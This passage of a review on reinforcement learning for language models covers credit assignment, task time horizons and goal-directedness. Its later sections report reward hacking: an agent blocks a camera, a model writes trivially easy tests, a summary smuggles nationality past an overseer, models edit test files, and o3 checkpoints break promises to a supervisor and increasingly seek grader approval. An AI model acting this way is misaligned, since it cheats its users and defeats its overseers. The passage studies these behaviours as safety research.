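Reliability = finished_base × (correct_RL − correct_base)

"Finished" is the share of attempts that end within the limit, and "correct" is the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%, while the RL model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Finishing more attempts accounts for 18 points of the 24-point gain (0.3 × 0.6), and getting more of the finished attempts right accounts for the other 6 (0.6 × 0.1).

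A third part, reach, covers problems on which the base model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Yang adds up the RL model's scores on these problems and subtracts the base model's scores on problems that the RL model always got wrong.

When answers to physics and mathematics problems were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score after RL, whether a rise or a fall, came from a change in how often the models finished. The base models could often solve the same problems with a higher limit. On problems where RL had helped at the 4,000-token limit, raising the limit to 64,000 tokens lifted the base models' score from 44% to 80%, above the RL models' 68% at 4,000 tokens.

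The results changed when Yang used the limit from each model's own RL training. For 16 of the 20 models, the base model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts at that limit. In this group, reliability added 3.2 points on average, while finishing added only 0.2. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the RL model had solved a physics problem, and judged that five showed a real difference in physics. In one group of 121 such cases, the base model solved 87 of the problems when given 56 more attempts. In other cases, the difference was in the form of the answer.

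This is strong evidence that RL on a single question mostly makes existing abilities more dependable, but the definition of reach is strict. If the base model never solved a problem but left even one attempt unfinished, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most models, and about a third in those whose base model often ran out of tokens. The starting models had also learned from stronger reasoning models, which may have left RL less to add. Language models did most of the reading of solutions, and a human checked only a sample.

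### Searches that depend on one another

Some tasks require information from outside the model. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use it in a second search. More attempts limited to one search each cannot replace the second search. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each can use up to T rounds of tool interaction.

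Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from two documents. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on expert searches, and the other by RL with a reward for the correct answer. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The search tasks allowed up to five rounds.

| Task | Base model | Fine-tuning | RL |
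|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the RL model solved 9 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and the fine-tuned model solved 1 that the RL model did not. Against the base model, the split was 5 to 1 in the RL model's favor. These counts are small, so chance could account for some of the difference. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved such a problem, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time. The evidence that RL did better than fine-tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it went beyond the base model.

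Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and fine-tuning to the learning signal, because both copies were trained on the same questions. But the fine-tuned copy was trained on one expert search per question, while the RL copy learned from many attempts of its own. The variety of searches may therefore matter as much as the reward. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned copy tried an average of 14.7 different search sequences, compared with 45.5 for the RL copy and 40.1 for the base model.

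The RL model did not learn to make longer chains of searches. Both it and the base model gained little beyond two rounds. On a single attempt at the dependent searches, the RL model scored slightly lower than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%). The researchers conclude that RL shifted probability towards strategies the base model already had, and that this made a few more problems solvable within 64 attempts. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' explanation for mathematics, although here the RL model's lead grew with more attempts.

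*KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes larger gains from training a search agent that started as the open model GLM 4.5 Air. On a task that involves writing reports from biomedical papers, the trained agent's single attempts scored as well on average as the best of eight attempts by the original model. The best of two attempts by the trained agent scored higher than the best of 16 by the original. The task gives partial credit, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the agent solved a problem the original model couldn't.

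Another agent in the same project answered questions that have a single correct answer. Of the questions that the original model had failed 16 times, the trained agent solved 37.2% at least once but not every time. The researchers had removed these questions from the training set, so the agent couldn't have learned their answers directly. But a model with a 5% chance of success fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the original model would have solved some of these questions with more attempts. In mathematics, many base models needed more than 16 attempts to catch up.

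### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

The starting point might also explain why some experiments find narrowing. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters and applied RL to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned a copy on example solutions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same questions, so RL refined those solutions rather than exploring others.

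Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found the crossover. Their models were also larger, and they allowed up to 1,024 attempts. A gain at 32 attempts therefore doesn't rule out a crossover at a higher number. Some of the earliest copies in the pretraining study also failed to improve, depending on the random seed.

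The study also compared the effects of model size and training data on harder mathematics problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the original, smaller model both before and after RL, but it did not gain more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-rich text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL much larger.

### Having the skills but not the combination

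*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes that these results seem to conflict because the models started in different states. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions already, RL can make them more frequent. If it has every component skill but almost never combines them correctly, RL may teach the combination, as long as some attempts succeed. If it lacks a skill, it probably needs other training first.

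Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 52814 into 28145, and G then turns 28145 into 58145. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL for three small models.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
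|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| F alone, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

All three models in the first row could perform each operation almost perfectly, but two of them learned nothing from RL. The third, Gemma, improved even though it had solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts at each. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once, which apparently gave RL some correct solutions to reinforce.

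The results support the part of the proposal about complete solutions more strongly than the part about separate skills. The models in the last row scored close to zero when Qu tested G by itself, yet RL helped them solve problems that required G, so they could evidently use it within a longer solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show that measuring separate skills adds anything to measuring complete solutions.

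The explanation is also easy to apply after the fact, as in Gemma's case, because one can always suppose that a model that improved had rare successes before training. Researchers can use it to make a real prediction only if they measure success on the RL training problems beforehand. Even then, it is better for predicting whether RL can start to work than how much the model will improve.

Other experiments mostly support the finding that a model can learn skills separately without being able to combine them, though RL can produce new combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to chain two algebra problems to chains of three to five, but it had no effect when fine-tuning had included no chains. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained by RL on two mathematical skills separately usually failed at problems that needed both. Training on combined problems works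 better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), including two-part problems in RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that RL on Countdown puzzles carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to solution structures absent from training.

### Making use of existing planning

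Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness compares a model's performance with the best it could achieve with its abilities. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of problems but could solve 20% if it always checked its work at the right moment, and random answers score zero. Its goal-directedness on this task is 0.5. If RL raises its score to 19% without improving its abilities, so that the best it could achieve is still 20%, its goal-directedness rises to 0.95.

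RL could affect planning in the same way. Base models can already plan a rhyme or choose an article to suit the next word, and Leela's chess network sometimes finds the right move by looking ahead but plays another. Changing what a model does at a few decision points could let its existing planning determine the response more often. The experiment that borrowed 4% of the RL model's tokens fits this idea, but it measured correct answers, not planning. Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words, and pausing to check a sum is different from choosing an action by its consequences.

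Results from the search agents suggest that RL also improves some of the skills themselves. When an agent's notes grow too long, it has to summarise them and decide what to keep. *KARL* reports a test in which the original model did the searching and the trained model did only the summarising. Accuracy rose from 44% to 54%, so the trained model was better at keeping useful information even when another model chose the searches.

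A direct test would look for the same plan inside a model before and after RL. If the plan were equally clear in both versions but changing it affected only the trained model's response, RL would have changed how the model uses the plan. If the plan appeared only after training, RL would have helped create it. Neither result would show which outcomes the model pursues when nobody has specified one, because the test covers only planning towards a requested answer.

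## Long horizons and credit assignment

An agent repairing a program may take hundreds of actions before it finds out whether the tests pass. If they do, some of those actions were essential, some made no difference, and a few may have been mistakes that it later undid. Credit assignment means working out which actions helped or hurt the result. It gets harder as the horizon, the number of steps ahead that training takes into account, gets longer. Researchers also use "horizon" for the length of task that a system can complete, which depends on other abilities as well.

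### How a late reward changes an early action

Many RL methods judge an action by its discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The developer chooses the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how much a reward of 1 adds to the return, depending on when it arrives.

| Steps until the reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
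|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 10 after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth 3.7 now, so training favours waiting. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 0.0003, so training favours taking the 1. With a factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor therefore affects which outcomes an agent learns to bring about, as well as how easily it learns.

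Methods like Q-learning pass a late reward back through their estimates of future reward, one step per update. In a corridor of 100 squares with a reward at the far end, the first walk raises only the estimate for the last square. The second walk raises the estimate for the square before it, and the estimate for the first square changes only after about 100 walks, unless the program applies the updates in reverse order. Policy gradient methods wait for the end of the attempt and adjust every action in it at once. This is quicker, but it doesn't distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

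### The same credit for every token

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common policy gradient method for language models, has the model make several attempts at the same problem and compares their rewards. An attempt with reward R receives the advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

*Self-Credit* (2026) explains that GRPO applies this number to every token the model wrote in the attempt. The formula has no discount, so the first token counts as much as the last.

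If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets 1.73. In a failed attempt, 39 correct steps get the same −0.58 as the one mistake that ruined it. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel out, because useful actions appear more often in successes, but in a group of eight, chance can easily hide that difference. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

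*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, says that GRPO works reasonably well when a model answers a single question in 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. Agents may take over 100 turns and produce up to a million tokens, and GRPO then gives choosing the right tool the same credit as routine formatting. With 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single turn. It also describes agents that fell into repetitive behaviour when trained this way.

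Finer methods aim to assign credit to individual turns. GiGPO, a method from 2025, compares attempts that reached the same situation. Suppose four attempts at an online shopping task reach the same page of search results. Two open one product and succeed, while two open another and fail. Comparing only what happened after that page credits the choice of product, regardless of what the agents did earlier. GiGPO adds this comparison to the ordinary GRPO advantage. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the comparison is unreliable when few attempts share a situation, because one lucky ending can then decide which choice looks better.

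Other methods use different evidence to assign credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the weight of the two comparisons from turn to turn, partly according to how probable the model's response was. *AgentOPSD* (2026) compares how probable each turn is under the model and under a teacher that has extra information.

The survey cites an experiment in which PPO, another widely used RL method, failed to learn effective behaviour over several turns from end-of-episode rewards, while a hierarchical credit method succeeded. So better credit assignment can determine whether an agent learns a long task at all. But these methods don't change the final reward, so they mainly affect how well training finds the actions that lead to it.

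### Remembering an event and crediting an action

An agent may remember everything it did and still not learn which action mattered. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates memory from credit assignment using two mazes. Each is a long corridor that ends in a junction with a reward on one side, and a sign shows the agent which side.

In the passive maze, the agent sees the sign at the start. Its only difficulty is remembering the sign, because any step that delays it in the corridor immediately brings a small penalty. In the active maze, the sign is one step behind the agent. Going back to read it brings no benefit until the end, when the agent can choose the correct side instead of guessing. Ni and colleagues define the credit assignment length as the smallest number of steps after which the best action has earned more total reward than any other.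 This length is 1 in the passive maze and the full length of the task in the active one.

Transformers solved passive mazes that required remembering a sign for 1,500 steps, while LSTMs, an older type of network, began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformers' failure can't be due to limited memory, since they had managed six times that length in the passive maze, or to trouble following the corridor, since they reached the junction. Using more than one layer helped a great deal at lengths of up to about 100 but not at longer ones, and four layers did no better than two.

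These were small networks trained from scratch, and the result may not hold for other training algorithms. A pretrained language model might read the sign from the beginning because it has learned from text that people read instructions first, so RL would only have to reinforce an existing habit. However, the later work on GRPO suggests that credit assignment over long horizons is still a problem for language-model agents, even though they can reread their earlier actions.

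### Carrying out many steps without a mistake

A system can know what to do at every step and still fail a long task through an occasional slip. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing H steps is p^H. The length it completes half the time is therefore

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

which is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. An improvement of less than one percentage point in each step makes the task ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. It assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the system never corrects a mistake.

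They then measured execution separately from planning and knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped common words to whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with constant reliability would have to fail at least 4.5% of its steps to do this badly.

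Larger models sustained the task for more turns, even though it required no more knowledge. Combining several parallel answers from a model did not reproduce the gain. Greater size therefore seems to improve execution in a way that extra storage alone doesn't explain.

The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free record, but earlier errors still made them worse. One might expect this of a system that predicts likely text, since a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

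Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. One explanation is that RL had made them aim at solving the task rather than continuing the text. But their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, so the result is weak evidence that RL made the models more goal-directed.

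Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add seven numbers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. Among the 2025 models, GPT-5 did best, adding 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. If every addition were equally reliable and no mistake could be corrected, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. Real tasks can go wrong in more ways, though they sometimes also give a model more ways to recover.

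### Tasks that take people a week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a task's length by how long people take to complete it. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, time experts on a set of tasks and fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time the experts needed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

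A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could solve them in parallel.

The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do almost everything in the test set. METR added much longer tasks and published new measurements in November, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human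 Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

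Progress has been slower on tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL is harder to apply to such tasks because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

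A longer time horizon does not by itself show that a model pursues goals more strongly. By the formula above, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% per step doubles the length of task a model can complete, even if the model is no more persistent. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is closer to goal-directedness, since it means resuming progress toward the goal after a setback, but it is also a skill, and a model can lack it even while making full use of its other abilities.

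Everitt and colleagues' ratio compares a model's results with the best its abilities allow, but METR's measure does not. If a model's results and the best it could achieve improve in proportion, the horizon grows and the ratio stays the same. METR's measure also doesn't distinguish giving up on a task the model could have finished from failing for lack of skill. Missing skills probably explain many failures. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Random slips alone would spread the failures more evenly over tasks of similar length.

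### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Long tasks may still require a predictive model of the environment that short ones don't. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such a model, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a particular next situation.

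The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can observe everything, has at least two actions and can get from any situation to any other. The agent receives a goal and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must reach each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Anyone who can observe its choices can then calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

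√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 with 11 subgoals and 0.07 with 101. A much weaker agent, with δ = 0.9, also has a maximum error of 0.07 if it can handle 1,001 subgoals. Long goals therefore require accurate knowledge even from an agent that usually fails. Rare events are an exception, since if P = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and 101 subgoals could be wrong by 0.005, five times the true value.

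In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, if a lever sometimes opens a door, the agent may aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, the lever must work about 70% of the time.

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent only at goals it must achieve with its next action, nobody can determine from its choices how likely its actions are to work. For example, if pulling a lever is the best way to open a door immediately, the agent pulls it whether it works 20% or 90% of the time. Such an agent therefore doesn't need to have learned these probabilities.

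They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments.

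The theorem concerns what can be inferred from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Even a complete lookup table would meet its conditions. A table of the quickest route between every pair of places contains enough information to reconstruct much of the road map, even though looking up a route requires no search. The theorem also requires competence at many goals that someone else supplies. A route program with no goal of its own could meet that requirement, but an agent that steadily pursued a single goal of its own might not.

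### Training one step at a time

If long horizons let training reward elaborate strategies, shortening the horizon could prevent the harmful ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this as a remedy for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary RL chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA sets the discount to zero and adds an approval score:

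reward for the step = immediate reward + approval

An overseer, either a person or another model, gives the approval score by judging how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The agent can therefore still learn to take useful early steps, but only those whose value the overseer recognises in advance.

The simplest test was a grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every move. The task was supposed to end when a camera detected the first box falling in, but the agent could deliver both boxes if it first pushed one in front of the camera to block its view. If this took 20 extra moves, the agent would lose 0.20 and earn another 1, so an agent that took the later reward into account learned to do it. With MONA, the moves that blocked the camera brought neither reward nor approval, and the agent delivered one box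 as intended.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each had two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary RL taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but only ordinary RL let the reward for the program influence how the model wrote the tests.

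In the last test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. After ordinary RL, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

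This works only if approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result, the model soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the copy.

MONA does not stop hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The agent may also learn to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Removing the training incentive for multi-step strategies does not guarantee that the agent won't have any. Next-token prediction also trains one step at a time, yet language models write coherent paragraphs and can plan a rhyme.

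MONA's main drawback is that it also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because the experts would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, since they thought developers could still handle reward hacking in those systems by monitoring. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

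## What reinforcement learning makes models aim at

MONA limits the strategies that training can reward. But even a correct reward may not determine which goal a model learns, as in the mazes where every door was red.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent only for collecting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in a random place, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

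Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new circumstances but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Falling into lava, by contrast, would be an ordinary failure of skill.

Langosco and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer a goal from an agent's path:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose an observer initially thinks "reach the coin" and "go right" are equally likely to be an agent's goal. Both goals produce the same path through every training level, so the odds stay even no matter how many levels the agent completes. Then the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level. If a coin-seeking agent would do this 5% of the time and an agent that goes right would do it 90% of the time, the probability of "go right" rises to about 95%.

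An agent can also collect coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that ignored the screen and moved right, sometimes jumping. The program got the coin in 55.5% of levels and the trained agent in about 59%. The difference might come entirely from the agent avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

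Varying the coin's position in training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to collect them wherever they appeared. The original levels already varied in their layout and obstacles, but the agent learned from that variety only how to get through them. In a similar maze experiment with cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

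An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step as a goal in itself. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. Arghal and colleagues studied a language-model agent that made a similar mistake, fetching a key on grids that had no door.

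### A habit, the task or the grader

A language model can also carry habits that earned reward in one setting into another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a language model from the AI company Reflection, describes training tasks in which simulated users left out necessary information, so follow-up questions helped. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations, until the developers added penalties for them.

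Another possible target is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high rewards without doing this. The definition covers seeking reward for its own sake and seeking it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training.

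| What the model learned | If its usual action stops helping the user | If the grader starts rewarding something the user doesn't want |
|---|---|---|
| A rewarded habit | repeats the action | repeats the action |
| Pursuit of the intended task | tries another way to help | keeps helping the user |
| Reward-seeking | does whatever it thinks will score well | switches to what the grader rewards |

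These are simplified cases, and a real model may combine them. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, and the degree can differ between settings such as programming and ordinary conversation.

Reward-seeking may be harder to train away than running to the right. Moving the coin in a few levels lowers the reward of an agent that always runs right. But the grader sets the reward on every training task, so a model that aims to satisfy the grader, and predicts it correctly, scores as well as one that aims to do the task. More varied tasks therefore can't penalise reward-seeking.

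### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then had both copies write programs and compared how often each used comprehensions. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

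Telling a model the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model may recognise that it is being tested. In one such trial, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader and someone else because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law favors comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must favor them too, and used them.

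The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = logit(p₁) − logit(p₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when it believes the grader prefers it and the other party doesn't, and p₂ is how often it uses the style when the preferences are reversed. A positive gap means the model favors the style it believes the grader prefers. The logit keeps this effect visible even when the model uses a style nearly always or almost never.

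To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users showed a small gap in the grader's favour. The researchers suspect that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. Even so, a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about what a model aims at.

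### How reward-seeking changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from an RL run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. For each checkpoint, the researchers fine-tuned 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They tested these copies on 14 sets of programming tasks.

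On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, while gaps between the other parties changed much less. The table shows the estimated probability that the gap grew, not how much it grew.

| Tasks | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
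| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the other ten sets, the probability exceeded 0.95 in 20 of 30 comparisons. The trend is therefore clear on average but not in every kind of task, and the researchers don't know why it is weak in some.

The gap might have grown only because later checkpoints remembered the documents better, as they did mention the invented preferences more often in their reasoning. When Højmark and colleagues counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each of the other parties. But this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses in each of the ten added sets, and none in several. The trend also held among responses of similar length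 and when the researchers measured the gap in plain percentages. They did not compare the grader with another authority on code, such as Python's official style guide, which would have tested whether the later checkpoints had only come to associate programming more closely with graders.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. To finish a programming task, the model needed a restricted tool, but it could get access only by promising a supervisor not to use it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

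| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. Anyone who saw only the results for that grader would conclude that RL had made the model more honest, since the rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%.

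The late checkpoint was also much more sensitive than the early one in a test about falsifying regulatory reports. The checks on memory and response length covered only the coding-style experiments, so the honesty result has less support. All these results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short.

### Models trained to exploit tests

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had trained two models by RL on programming tasks where accepted solutions earned a reward. Both learned to edit the files containing the tests instead of solving the tasks. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a change in belief about the grader affected these models' use of comprehensions on short Python tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in use between the two beliefs was 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese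 company Moonshot, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The gaps were generally larger on the other tasks and coding styles too. The main exception was Kimi on the promise task, where the measurements were very uncertain because it almost never used one of the styles. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that trick. But the researchers compared the trained models with the original models, not with copies given the same amount of RL on tests they couldn't exploit, so some of the increase may come from RL in general.

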